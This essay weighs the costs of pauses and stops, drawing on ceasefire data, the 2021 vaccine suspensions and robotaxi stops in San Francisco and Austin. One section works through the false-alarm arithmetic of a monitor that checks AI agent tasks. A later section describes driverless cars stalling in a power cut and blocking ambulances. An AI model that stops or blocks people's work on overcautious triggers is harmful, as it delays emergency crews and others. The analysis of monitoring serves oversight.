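Wars rarely end for five years, but ceasefires are very common. Researchers at ETH Zurich and the Peace Research Institute Oslo have compiled a dataset of 2,202 ceasefires declared in civil conflicts from 1989 to 2020, according to Peace Science Digest's *Costs and Considerations for Meaningful Ceasefires*. They come from 109 conflicts in 66 countries. Sudan had 169, the most of any country, and India and the Philippines each had more than 150.

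*Faltering ceasefires as substitutes for peace agreements* (Ruohomäki, 2025) reports that 76% of the ceasefires were a simple halt with no monitoring, 17% included monitoring, and only 7% were meant to end the war for good. The dataset gives each ceasefire's start date, but there is no reliable figure for how long they typically last. Some expire on a fixed date. Others have no end date, and violations become more frequent until nobody can say which day the ceasefire ended. One shooting doesn't end a ceasefire, and political support for it can collapse before anybody fires.

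Ceasefires become more likely as the number of deaths rises, Peace Science Digest reports, so a simple before-and-after comparison would flatter them.

Armand, Marending and Vysotskaya (2023), in *Windows of peace*, a study for a UN University institute, reduced this problem by looking for a sudden change in deadly violence on the date a ceasefire took effect. They divided the world into squares one degree of latitude and longitude wide and recorded whether deadly violence had occurred in each square where the signatories had been active. Any gradual decline already under way would show up in the trend, so only a break at the starting date would count as the effect of the ceasefire.

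Violence fell only slightly across 1,547 ceasefires in 62 countries. The share of map squares with violence dropped by 0.4 percentage points, or 4.6% of its average level. In places with recent fighting, it dropped by 3.4 points, or 12.4%. All of the reduction came from fighting that involved a government. Fighting between non-state groups and attacks on civilians didn't change.

These figures probably understate what a good ceasefire can do, since about three-quarters of the sample had no meaningful way to check compliance. A square with one death counts the same as a square with a hundred, so a ceasefire that reduced a major battle to occasional sniping would appear to have achieved nothing there. The result for civilians covers only attacks aimed at them, and fewer battles should still mean fewer civilians dying in the crossfire.

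Armand and colleagues also found that places became about 5% brighter at night after a ceasefire began, which they take as a sign of economic recovery. The effect was temporary. It was strongest in squares without recent fighting, so it seems to reflect shops and factories reopening in a safer region more than repairs where there had been fighting.

When outsiders push for ceasefires without the means to back them up, the effect may be smaller still. In March 2020 the UN Secretary-General called for a global ceasefire because of the pandemic. Peace Science Digest reports a significant increase in ceasefires that month, but says later studies suggest it did little to reduce violence.

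### The last hours before a deadline

Armies, like traders near a circuit breaker's threshold, can anticipate a halt. Negotiators signed the armistice that ended the First World War shortly after 5 a.m. on 11 November 1918, and it took effect at 11 a.m. Some American commanders kept attacking during those six hours. The historian Joseph Persico estimated that about 2,700 men died on the Western Front that day. The terms already required Germany to leave the land it occupied, so capturing more of it that morning achieved almost nothing.

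On 11 August 2006, the UN Security Council called for an end to the war between Israel and Hezbollah in Lebanon, and the ceasefire began on 14 August. Jan Egeland, then the UN's humanitarian chief, said that 90% of Israel's cluster bomb strikes had come in the last 72 hours of the war. Cluster bombs scatter small bombs over a wide area, and many of these didn't explode on landing but killed and injured people long after the ceasefire started. If the approaching deadline prompted those strikes, their casualties are part of the harm the ceasefire caused.

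A late offensive makes more military sense when a ceasefire leaves both armies where they stand, because each keeps whatever it has just captured. Negotiators can reduce this incentive by basing the ceasefire line on where the front was at an earlier date, or by moving both armies back from the line. They can also shorten the time between agreeing to the ceasefire and its start. Some delay is hard to avoid, because soldiers will keep shooting until they hear about the ceasefire, but orders reach most units much faster now than in 1918.

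### What armed groups do with the time

Luttwak's claim that armies rearm during a truce is undisputed. Peace Science Digest lists resupply, regrouping and consolidating control of territory among the benefits for a party that has no interest in peace. Ruohomäki adds intelligence gathering, and notes that some fighters deliberately break a ceasefire to see how the enemy or the monitors will react. After Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023, many Western governments and politicians opposed an early ceasefire because they feared that Hamas would regroup.

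Rearming during a ceasefire does not necessarily make a war longer or deadlier. If both sides recover equally, neither is closer to winning, and the next round may be bloodier. If one side recovers faster, the war may end sooner, or the weaker side may break the truce early to stop its rival from getting stronger. Troops and shells can also reach the front without a truce, so blaming the ceasefire for a later offensive requires knowing how many would have arrived anyway.

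Armand and colleagues note that a ceasefire can also displace violence, because an armed group covered by it in one place can send its fighters elsewhere. They found no average increase in fighting among non-state groups or in attacks on civilians, so displacement doesn't seem to cancel out the benefit in general, though it could still happen in particular wars.

In Myanmar, a few armed groups used ceasefires to make money. From the 1990s, the army handed out land concessions in the ceasefire zones along the borders with China and Thailand, where there is timber, jade and opium. Leaders of ethnic armed groups also profited, and people lost their land to both sides. Ruohomäki writes that the ceasefires lasted as long as both sides profited, without any political progress.

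### Truces as part of a negotiation

Sticher criticizes much of this research for treating a ceasefire as the end of a war, and so counting the end of a temporary truce as the start of a new one. Many truces are tactical steps within a continuing war. A government may refuse one early on to keep up military pressure, and accept one later because fighting has begun to endanger a deal both sides want. The purpose of a ceasefire therefore changes as talks progress, and outside powers can do harm by pushing for the same thing at every stage.

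Colombia is Sticher's opening example. In 2012 President Juan Manuel Santos announced peace talks with the FARC, the country's largest rebel group, and said that military operations would continue until there was an agreement. The FARC declared six unilateral ceasefires during the public talks and mostly kept them, while the army mostly carried on fighting. After two and a half years, Santos suspended air strikes. The FARC broke its ceasefire about a month later and the strikes resumed, but Santos suspended them again once the two sides agreed to speed up the talks and reduce the fighting. Fighting between them killed hardly anyone in the year before the final agreement of 2016.

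Several of the truces in Colombia count as failures, but each showed the government whether the FARC's leaders could control their own fighters, which it needed to know before it signed anything. Keeping a ceasefire is a harder test of that control than fighting, because one angry local commander can wreck it. Failed truces might therefore make later ones last longer. In Colombia, truces seem to have taught the two sides something that battles could not, whereas Luttwak thinks a truce stops them from learning.

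One success can't show how often this happens. Parties that have tried many truces have usually also fought for a long time, so a later truce may hold because they are tired. Broken truces can also convince a party that the next one will fail. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, has accused Russia of violating 25 ceasefire agreements since 2014 and argues that none will hold without credible security guarantees. Observers on the Ukrainian side gained more evidence for that view during the Easter truce of 2025, when, according to Ruohomäki, more than 2,000 Russian violations were recorded. That count doesn't measure deaths or show how many attacks there would have been that weekend without a truce.

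Ruohomäki advises linking a ceasefire to political talks and having third parties monitor it. Without monitors, each side blames the other for the first shot, and the truce tends to collapse quickly. Monitors can often establish who fired, though they can't punish anyone and would lose one side's trust if they tried.

### Counting the lives saved by a truce that fails

Whether a failed truce saves lives depends on how much it delays the end of the war. Suppose a war kills 50 people a day, and a 60-day truce cuts this to 5 a day before fighting resumes at the old rate. During the truce, 300 people die instead of 3,000.

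| Effect of the truce on the end of the war | Change in total deaths |
|---|---|
| The war ends on the same day as it would have anyway | −2,700 |
| It ends 30 days later | −1,200 |
| It ends 60 days later | +300 |
| It ends 120 days later | +3,300 |

The first row could describe a war that stops when a foreign backer cuts off the money on a fixed date. The truce then permanently removes 60 days of fighting. In the third row, the armies resume where they left off, so the truce only delays the deaths from fighting, and the 300 people who died during it are extra. Luttwak's argument holds only if the war resembles the last row or becomes more intense after the truce. The break-even point is 54 days.

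The 2025 Gaza truce lasted from 19 January to 18 March. Over the previous 15 weeks, Gaza's health ministry, which doesn't separate civilians from fighters, had counted about 5,000 deaths, or 48 a day. Gaza officials reported that Israeli fire killed roughly 150 people during the truce. At the earlier rate, about 2,800 people would have died in those 58 days, about 2,600 more than the reported toll.

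Israel resumed its attacks on 18 March, and the ministry reported more than 400 deaths that day. By the time another ceasefire began in October, it had counted more than 13,000 deaths since March, or about 65 a day. At that rate, the earlier truce would have caused more deaths than it prevented if it had lengthened the war by at least 40 days. The same would be true if it had caused most of the rise from 48 deaths a day to 65, because an extra 17 a day over almost seven months comes to about 3,500.

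Nobody can find out whether either of these happened. Hamas may have regrouped during the truce, and Israel certainly had time to prepare a new offensive. But Israel's government might have stepped up its attacks that spring anyway, and without a truce the war might have lasted until October or well beyond. The 2,600 figure also depends on an assumption, that the death rate of the previous 15 weeks would have continued for the next eight. This assumption is much smaller because it covers two months instead of the rest of the war.

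A truce can also change who is in danger when the fighting resumes. During the truce between January and March 2025, Hamas released Israeli hostages, Israel released Palestinian prisoners, and aid entered Gaza. The released hostages were no longer in Gaza when the fighting resumed in March. A truce that lets civilians leave a front line, or lets doctors treat people who would otherwise have died of their wounds, prevents some deaths even if the war later continues unchanged.

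## How sure must a trigger be before a pause is worth its cost?

If a pause does little harm and the danger is grave, stopping can make sense even when 99 alarms out of 100 are false. If the pause causes deaths, as halting a vaccination campaign can, the danger has to be much more likely or much larger to justify it. Regulators often have to decide on a suspicion, unlike outside powers calling for a truce, who act when people are already dying.

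### The basic rule

Suppose a pause costs C whether or not the danger is real. If it is real, carrying on would cause a loss L, and the pause would prevent a share e of that loss. Let p be the probability that the danger is real. On average the pause prevents p × e × L, so it pays only if that is more than C:

p > C / (e × L)

Say a factory can shut down for a day to inspect a boiler, at a cost of $50,000. An explosion would cost $5 million, and an inspection would prevent 80% of that loss by catching most faults in time. The shutdown is worth its cost if the chance of an explosion is above $50,000 divided by $4 million, or 1.25%. If inspectors miss so many faults that the shutdown would prevent only 10% of the loss, that threshold rises to 10%.

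C includes early action, displacement and rebound, as well as harm during the pause. If a pause only delays the harm, e is zero, and no degree of certainty about the trigger makes the pause worthwhile.

### Why most alarms about rare dangers are false

Imagine a monitor that checks computer tasks, perhaps those of AI agents. It catches 95% of harmful tasks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, which sounds accurate. But only 1 task in 10,000 is harmful. Out of a million tasks, the numbers are:

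| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |
| Alarms | 95 | 9,999 | 10,094 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms, or 0.94%, are real. People who hear "95%" and assume that most alarms are real are ignoring how rare the danger is, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy.

Suppose each stop costs $200 and, if the task is harmful, prevents all of its harm. Stopping on all 10,094 alarms would cost about $2.02 million.

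| Loss from one harmful task | Threshold, C / (e × L) | Loss prevented by 95 real stops | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 2% | $0.95 million | loses $1.07 million |
| $100,000 | 0.2% | $9.5 million | gains $7.48 million |

The monitor makes the same errors in both rows, but it wastes money in the first and is well worth its cost in the second. It breaks even when a harmful task costs about $21,250.

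Catching more of the harmful tasks would hardly raise the share of alarms that are real, because even a monitor that caught every one would be right in only 0.99% of its alarms. Cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.5% would nearly double that share. Axelsson reached the same conclusion about software that detects hackers in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. Under a reasonable set of assumptions, the false alarm rate limits how well such software performs, and the rate it needs may be too low to achieve.

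*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the resulting dilemma, in which acting on every alarm is expensive but ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. One solution is to run a second check before stopping a task. If the second check has the same error rates as the first and their mistakes are unrelated, about 90 harmful tasks and 100 harmless ones will fail both, so nearly half of the remaining alarms will be real. Stopping the tasks that fail both then saves money even if each harmful task would cause a loss of only $10,000, as long as each second check costs less than about $85. In practice, two checks often make the same mistakes, and a harmful task may do its damage while the second check runs.

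### When a pause buys information

A pause is worth more if somebody will learn something during it that could change the decision. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that a product is dangerous. If it is, leaving it on sale will do 1,000 units of harm. Withdrawing it would lose 200 units of benefits. The expected loss is 100 units from leaving the product on sale and 200 from withdrawing it, so with no further information the regulator should leave it on sale.

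If a pause would reveal whether the product is dangerous, the regulator could withdraw it only if it was. The expected cost would fall from 100 units to 20, a 10% chance of a withdrawal that costs 200. The information is therefore worth 80 units, and a pause that costs less is worthwhile even if it prevents no harm directly.

Information is worth less when the regulator is already nearly certain. If the pause causes 40 units of harm, it is worthwhile only when the probability of danger is between 5% and 80%. Below 5%, the regulator should leave the product on sale, and above 80% it should withdraw the product immediately. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, derived the same pattern for doctors, who should order a test only if the probability of disease lies between two thresholds. Outside that range, the result wouldn't change the treatment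 enough to justify the test.

This also limits how long a pause should last. If a laboratory result is due on day five, waiting until then may be sensible. Once it has arrived, waiting a sixth day does as much harm as each earlier day and provides no new information, unless another result is on its way.

The information gained also counts in favor of a pause only if investigators could not get it without pausing. They can often study a product while people go on using it, and then the pause must be justified some other way, usually by preventing harm while they work. Much of the disagreement about the 2021 vaccine suspensions is about whether they were justified on either ground.

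### The vaccine suspensions of 2021

In March 2021, European governments suspended AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine after reports of blood clots. Three Nordic countries suspended it on 11 March. By 15 March, 18 countries had done so, according to *Can a supranational medicines agency restore trust after vaccine suspensions?* (Albanese, Fallucchi and Verheyden, 2022). On 18 March the European Medicines Agency (EMA), the EU's drug regulator, said the vaccine's benefits outweighed its risks, and 15 governments reinstated it within hours. Most suspensions lasted about a week or less, but Denmark and Norway never resumed using the vaccine.

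The American pause concerned Johnson & Johnson's single-dose vaccine, which uses similar technology. It ran from 13 to 23 April.

The table combines counts from *The impact of pausing the Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine on uptake in Europe* (Jain and Lorgelly, 2022), *Updated Recommendations from the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices* (MacNeil, Su and colleagues, 2021), the Belgian medicines regulator AFMPS, the Cyprus Press and Information Office (2021), and the American health agencies CDC and FDA (2021).

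| Cases known by | Vaccine | Cases under review | Vaccinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 March | AstraZeneca | 30 clots of various kinds | about 5 million people |
| 16 March | AstraZeneca | 25 clots of two rare kinds | about 20 million people |
| 22 March | AstraZeneca | 86 clots in veins of the brain or abdomen, 18 fatal | about 25 million people |
| 12 April | Johnson & Johnson | 6 brain clots with low platelets | 6.8 million doses |
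| 21 April | Johnson & Johnson | 15 clots with low platelets, 3 fatal | 7.98 million doses |

The warning sign was the kind of clot rather than the number. Thirty clots among five million vaccinated people was no more than the EMA would expect without any vaccine. But some patients had clots in unusual places together with a shortage of platelets, the cells that help blood to clot, and that combination is normally very rare. The danger turned out to be real but small, so in the formula p was close to 1, but L was so low that the pause could still fail the test.

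### What the interruptions cost

In *Interrupting vaccination policies can greatly spread SARS-CoV-2*, Faranda, Alberti and colleagues (2021) modeled the vaccination suspensions in Italy and France. Their model moves people between four groups (susceptible, exposed, infected and recovered) and assumes 100,000 vaccinations a day. They ran it 1,000 times with uninterrupted vaccination and 1,000 times with a gap, and compared deaths over 500 days.

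| | Italy | France |
|---|---|---|
| Extra COVID-19 deaths from a 3-day stop | 260 | 130 |
| From a 7-day stop | 790 | 160 |
| From a 14-day stop | 1,700 | 430 |
| From a 500-day stop | 9,000 | 1,200 |
| Clot deaths from 500 days of vaccination, worst case | 280 | 300 |

The largest figures are for a 500-day stop, which amounts to withdrawing the vaccine without replacing it. The last row also covers 500 days, so it isn't comparable with a three-day stop. Even if the vaccine caused every clot and every clot was fatal, it would have caused about two clot deaths in each country over three days.

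The model probably overestimates COVID-19 deaths. It starts with 200,000 infected people in Italy and applies a death rate of 1.5% a day, which gives 3,000 deaths a day when Italy was recording about 400. If the extra deaths are too high by the same factor, a three-day stop caused about 35 extra deaths in Italy instead of 260. The model also leaves out other vaccines that some people could have had instead. On the other hand, it doesn't include any lasting loss of confidence.

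Even 35 deaths is far more than two. The pause postponed 300,000 vaccinations, so it would have prevented more deaths than it caused only if the vaccine killed more than 100 people per million vaccinated. By 22 March, regulators knew of fewer than one death per million. Some deaths surely went unreported, but it is very unlikely that more than 99% of them did.

Clinics could reduce the harm from a pause by vaccinating faster afterwards. When Faranda and colleagues doubled the vaccination rate in their model for as many days as the pause had lasted, the extra deaths roughly halved. The rest remained because people who caught the virus during the pause had already passed it on.

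American figures support the same conclusion. The CDC estimated that using the Johnson & Johnson vaccine for another six months, at half the earlier rate, would prevent between 586 and 1,435 deaths and cause 26 cases of the clotting syndrome. The ten-day pause was about an eighteenth of that period, which suggests that it allowed roughly 30 to 80 deaths and prevented one or two cases of the syndrome. This is a rough upper estimate for that rate of use, because it assumes the missed doses were never given, when many people could have had theirs later.

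The balance of benefit and risk was much closer for younger women than for older women. For every million doses given to women aged 50 or over, the CDC expected the vaccine to prevent 394 deaths over a month and cause one case of the syndrome. For women aged 18 to 49, it expected six prevented deaths and seven cases, and 13 of the 15 patients so far had been in that group. A pause for younger women alone would have avoided most of the clots while giving up only a small fraction of the prevented deaths. The CDC's advisers worried that such a restriction would be harder to administer and would limit people's choices. They voted 10 to 4 to resume for all adults, and the four who voted no wanted a stronger warning for younger women.

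The harm from a pause also depends on what people can use instead. Americans had two other vaccines, but South Africa had none when it paused Johnson & Johnson's in April, as PLOS Blogs' *So What Was the Impact of Those Covid Vax Safety Pauses?* points out. The pause interrupted the vaccination of frontline health workers for two weeks as the country's third wave was beginning.

### Did the pauses damage trust?

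Critics feared that a brief pause would put people off vaccines for much longer. The pause clearly hurt the image of the paused vaccine, Johnson & Johnson's. The share of American adults willing to take it fell from 49% before the pause to 19% six days after the pause began, MacNeil and colleagues report. In a survey of 557 unvaccinated adults, summarised by the Alliance for Pandemic Preparedness, 58% guessed that there had been at least 100 cases of the brain clot, when there had been six.

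It is much less clear that people avoided vaccination altogether. Using difference-in-differences, Jain and Lorgelly compared 19 European countries that paused AstraZeneca with nine that didn't. The share of adults with a first dose of any vaccine was about half a percentage point lower in the countries that paused, a difference that was not statistically significant. The results imply a margin of error of about six points either way, so the study can't rule out an effect large enough to matter.

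The comparison may also understate the damage, because people hear about other countries' decisions. Petersen, Jørgensen and Lindholt (2021), in *Did the European suspension of the AstraZeneca vaccine decrease vaccine acceptance*, found that acceptance fell in several countries partly in response to suspensions elsewhere.

*Trust and COVID-19 vaccine hesitancy* (Carrieri, Guthmuller and Wübker, 2023) avoided this problem by tracking attitudes across the EU week by week. Hesitancy rose by four percentage points in the week after the suspensions, then mostly subsided. The increase came from people with little trust in science, while those with high trust barely reacted. Albanese and colleagues found a much larger recovery around Luxembourg, where willingness to be vaccinated rose by almost 50 points after the EMA's statement. But that estimate rests on about 130 survey responses close to the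 announcement, and the true rise could be anywhere from about 14 to 93 points.

In the United States, the dispute is about why vaccination slowed that spring. Kohler (2022), in *Modeling Vaccination as a Diffusion Process*, a Stanford undergraduate thesis, estimates that the pause led to 11 million fewer people being vaccinated by mid-June and as many as 500 extra deaths. The COVID States Project's *Update on the Johnson & Johnson vaccine pause* found no effect on people's intentions and argues that the country was running out of people keen to be vaccinated.

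Kohler's figure depends on a model of how quickly vaccinations would have continued without the pause. If the modelled pace is too high, some of the slowdown attributed to the pause would have happened anyway. The surveys give some reason to suspect this. *Impact of vaccine pause due to Thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome* (Salmon, Schuh and colleagues, 2022) found that hesitancy among unvaccinated Americans was already rising by 0.7 points a day before the pause. It rose by 0.4 points a day during the pause and levelled off afterwards. Part of the rise must have come from willing people getting vaccinated and leaving the group, so these trends can't show that the pause was harmless. A large lasting effect looks unlikely, but even a small one would add to the pause's harm because it would apply to millions of people.

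### The regulators' defence

American regulators said the pause gave them time to tell doctors how to recognise the syndrome and what to use instead of heparin, the blood thinner doctors usually give for clots. The CDC and FDA warned that heparin could be dangerous for these patients. This reason for pausing doesn't depend on how many clots the pause prevented. The pause also prompted the agencies to look for cases, which may be partly why the count rose from six to 15 in nine days.

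Better treatment seems to have saved lives. Arachchillage, Crossette‐Thambiah and colleagues (2022), in *Cerebral vein thrombosis after ChAdOx1 nCov‐19 vaccination*, report that about half of the patients in the first published series died. The death rate was 22% in the United Kingdom by June 2021 and later about 5% in Australia. They credit earlier recognition and prompt treatment, but doctors who are looking for a syndrome also find milder cases, which lowers the death rate even if treatment doesn't improve. If treatment advice accounted for the whole fall from 50% to 22%, it would have saved about seven of the 26 patients the CDC expected over the next six months.

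Saving seven lives is a real benefit, but it is smaller than the likely harm from ten days without the vaccine. Doctors also probably did not need a pause to get the advice. The United Kingdom never suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine, and deaths among its patients still fell. European doctors had described the syndrome in two papers published on 9 April, four days before the American pause began. Similarly, 12 European countries restricted AstraZeneca to older people based on evidence assembled in April, when most of them were using the vaccine again.

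The best argument for a pause over an alert alone is that a pause attracts more attention. In one poll reported by PolitiFact, 91% of Americans had heard about the pause, and 88% of those called it responsible. A letter to doctors would be very unlikely to reach so many people. Regulators who are visibly willing to stop a vaccine may also find it easier to persuade people that the others are safe. Jain and Lorgelly conclude that fear of losing public confidence does not justify skipping the usual safety procedures.

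But publicity didn't ensure that patients heard the warning. Salmon and colleagues found 30 people who had received the Johnson & Johnson vaccine after the pause, and about a fifth of them said nobody had told them about the risk of clots.

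## What have automatic stops in driverless cars shown?

Software in a driverless car has a fraction of a second to decide whether to stop, and must also choose where. In October 2023, a car in San Francisco made a pedestrian's injuries much worse by driving on towards a supposedly safer stopping place. In December 2025, other driverless cars blocked streets in the same city by staying where they were.

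Automatic stops in driverless cars are the best-documented cases of AI systems stopping themselves in public. Anyone can film the cars, and their own sensors record each stop in detail. California also has an official measure, the "stoppage event", a stop of two minutes or more in which a car can't proceed without outside help. Companies often keep their totals confidential, but some figures have become public because of serious incidents.

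### The minimal risk condition

When a driverless car can't continue its trip, it is supposed to reach a *minimal risk condition*, the industry's term for a safe state. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that the term overstates how safe the car must be. The engineering standard behind it requires only a stable, stopped condition that reduces crash risk, even if the remaining risk is not minimal.

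Cruise, a driverless taxi company owned mostly by General Motors, had its cars stop in different ways depending on how much of the car still worked. With a moderate fault, the car pulled over at the side of the road. With a more serious one, it slowed gradually and avoided places such as junctions. If the main self-driving system failed completely, it stopped quickly in its lane.

A driverless car that stops in its lane can cause a crash or trap an ambulance behind it. Pulling over avoids that, but the car has to keep driving just after something has gone wrong, when its software may have inaccurate information about its surroundings. Anyone who stops a software agent halfway through a task faces a similar choice.

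### The Cruise collision

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian who was crossing a San Francisco street against the signal. The impact threw her in front of a Cruise car with nobody inside. The times below come from Koopman and from an investigation report that Cruise (2024) released, which includes an analysis by the engineering firm Exponent.

| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | What happened |
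|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at about 22 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, about 21 feet ahead of it |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car's software orders it to brake and steer away |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, with her trapped underneath |
| about 5 | Remote staff connect to the car, which is still moving |
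| 5.8 | The software detects a problem with the wheels and orders a stop |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good, having dragged her about 20 feet |

The first stop lasted one-twentieth of a second. The software correctly detected a collision but placed it on the side of the car instead of the front, because the laser sensors it used to locate the impact detected only the pedestrian's raised leg, which was sticking out towards the next lane. The software was designed to stop the car in the outermost lane after a side impact, whereas a frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop and kept the car still.

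The car was already in the outermost lane, but its digital map had the edge of that lane wrong, so the software searched for a better place to stop. Exponent treats the misjudged impact as the root cause and the map error as a contributing factor. The car would probably not have moved if the software had got either the impact or the lane edge right.

Exponent thinks a human driver probably couldn't have avoided hitting the pedestrian, but says an alert driver would not have driven on without checking what had happened. Koopman is more critical of the car's behaviour before the impact, because it didn't slow down even though its cameras had a clear view of the Nissan hitting someone in the next lane.

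Other automatic stops in the same incident reduced the harm. The car first braked for an object it had failed to identify, because its software treated unknown objects as possible people. The stop for the wheel problem then ended the dragging, which might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet. Most of the extra injury came from the car moving again too soon after a stop, so this case does not show that cautious stopping is dangerous.

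Koopman suggests that criticism of earlier robotaxis for blocking traffic may have encouraged Cruise to have its cars move off quickly. He recommends a brief wait for remote help after any collision. Cruise's remote staff connected within about five seconds and could see and hear what had happened, so even a short wait might have been enough, and it would have barely delayed other drivers.

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covers the 950 copies of the driverless software that had the fault. The company changed the part that detects collisions and chooses the response, and says that a car with the update would have stayed still on 2 October. It estimated that without the fix, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven only a little over five million miles, so the figure of 100 million looks optimistic,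 although one collision is weak evidence about a rate.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and two days later the company halted its driverless cars everywhere. The state accused Cruise of failing to tell it about the dragging when they met. Koopman thinks this failure, more than the collision itself, was arguably the main reason the service had to shut down.

### The San Francisco power cut

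On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Cars from Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns to cross. Sometimes the software also sends a request to a remote worker to confirm that crossing is safe, and the car waits for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company added these checks as a precaution in its early days, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

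In this outage too, Waymo's cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours, although some traffic lights were out by noon, according to the company's account to the state regulator (Waymo, 2026). At about 3 p.m. Waymo began calling cars back to the depot because its own buildings had lost power. At about 5 p.m. the cars' requests for confirmation rose far above their usual level and answers slowed down, and some cars sat at dark junctions while they waited. At about 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended its taxi service and sped up its efforts to park the cars or bring them back. It resumed most of the service the next day.

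Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of these stops, and people had to retrieve it after the others. The total includes ordinary delays, such as traffic jams, so it overstates how often cars got stuck at dark traffic lights. Waymo also says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day.

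San Francisco's county transportation authority gave a more critical account. After a public hearing in March, it reported that Waymo cars had delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut (SFCTA, 2026). The agency also says that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it seems to have mistaken the number of stops for the number of cars.

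Getting help was also slow. According to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, city dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency crews 31 times, and one call took 53 minutes to reach a person. The hotline is for times when a stopped car is in the way, so it is likely to be busiest when many cars have stopped.

### When a whole fleet stops at once

Koopman recommends that a driverless car wait for a human after a collision, and doing so would probably have spared the pedestrian in 2023 much of her injury. The same precaution jammed streets during the power cut. Collisions are rare and happen to one car at a time, but a power cut puts hundreds of cars in the same difficulty within an hour.

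Suppose ten remote workers can each answer two requests a minute, or 20 in total. On a normal evening, five requests arrive every minute and cars hardly wait. A power cut then raises this to 30 a minute. The backlog grows by ten every minute, so after half an hour 300 cars are waiting, and the next one to ask will block the road for 15 minutes before it gets an answer. The sixfold rise in requests causes this delay, even though each car follows the same rule as before and each answer takes a worker the same time.

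Delays can also compound, because a waiting car holds up the traffic behind it, which may include other robotaxis. According to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, some Waymo cars were blocking others, so staff may have needed to free them in a particular order. That is hard if the system handles each car separately.

Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide at the time of the March hearing, or about one for every 43 cars, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). That may be plenty when few cars need help. Hiring enough operators for the worst hour of the year would be expensive and would leave most of them idle most of the time, so it makes more sense to cut the number of requests for help.

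Waymo staff can now mark a region as having a power cut, which lets cars there cross dark junctions without sending a request, according to a company manager at a hearing covered in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026). A sudden rise in requests about dark traffic lights now also sets off an internal alert. In December, Waymo suspended service almost an hour after requests surged, so an earlier warning could keep many cars from joining the queue.

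Crossing without confirmation could cause collisions that a remote worker would have prevented. Waymo says the 7,000 crossings in December passed without incident. That is reassuring, but the true risk could still plausibly be as high as one incident in 2,300 crossings, and remote workers had approved some of the 7,000.

A fix for power cuts may also do little for the next unusual event. On 4 July 2026, more than 30 Waymo cars got stuck for hours in the only parking area for San Francisco's fireworks show, KQED (2026) reported. The mayor then asked the state to regulate how the cars perform in extraordinary conditions as well as typical ones. An earthquake would be much harder to handle. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warns that hundreds of frozen robotaxis could get in the way after one, and that remote workers might be unable to reach the cars.

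### Fire engines and ambulances

The problem began before the power cut. The City and County of San Francisco's *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023) lists almost 600 reported incidents under the heading of unexpected stops, from the launch of driverless services to August 2023. The city thought this was probably a fraction of the true number. Its fire department had written 55 reports of driverless cars getting in its way, most of them since May, according to Mission Local (2023). By June the department had changed the title of its report form from "Unusual Occurrence" to "Autonomous Vehicle Incident".

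These counts are hard to interpret. San Francisco's busiest fire engine alone answers about 9,100 calls a year, so 55 incidents across the whole department affected a very small share of calls. But the total includes only cases that crews wrote up, and the companies didn't disclose their own figures. Many of the reports describe cars that drove into an emergency scene, which a rule about where to stop wouldn't prevent.

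On 1 March 2026, a Waymo car stopped in the middle of a street in Austin, Texas, and blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting. The Austin Chronicle reported that the ambulance took another route. A spokesperson for the ambulance service told The Texas Tribune (2026) that crews had resolved the problem quickly and that it had not significantly affected patients. The same stop could have led to a death if there had been no other route.

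By July, the American road safety regulator, NHTSA, had described "a clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency crews. It told developers to fix the problem and called them to meetings. In its letter, NHTSA rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases" and pointed out that human drivers who obstruct crews can face fines or jail.

California has gone further with a law requiring companies, from 1 July 2026, to let emergency crews reach a human operator within 30 seconds. This addresses the 53-minute call, but it doesn't guarantee that the operator can move the car, and San Francisco's fire department says remote operators sometimes can't. City officials also want Waymo's software to receive their "avoid the area" notices automatically, so that the cars stay away from emergencies. Waymo would not commit to this at the March hearing.

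### What cautious stopping prevents

Waymo says its cars have had 88% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death in San Francisco than human drivers would have. That reduction comes from the whole driving system, which also never drives drunk or tired. No company runs a second fleet without cautious stops, so nobody knows how much of the reduction comes from the stops.

Cautious stopping would matter even if it accounted for only a small share of the crashes Waymo's cars avoid. Suppose human drivers would have 100 serious crashes over a certain distance and Waymo's cars have 12. If cautious stopping prevents a tenth of the 88 avoided crashes, that is about nine. Stopped cars would have to cause about nine equally serious injuries over the same distance, for instance by delaying ambulances, to cancel out that benefit.

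The known cases fall far short of showing harm on that scale, but they are a poor guide to the total because crash statistics don't include patients who get worse when an ambulance arrives late. Stops during a single disaster could also do more harm than years of ordinary stops, because the cars would block the most streets just when ambulances needed to get through.

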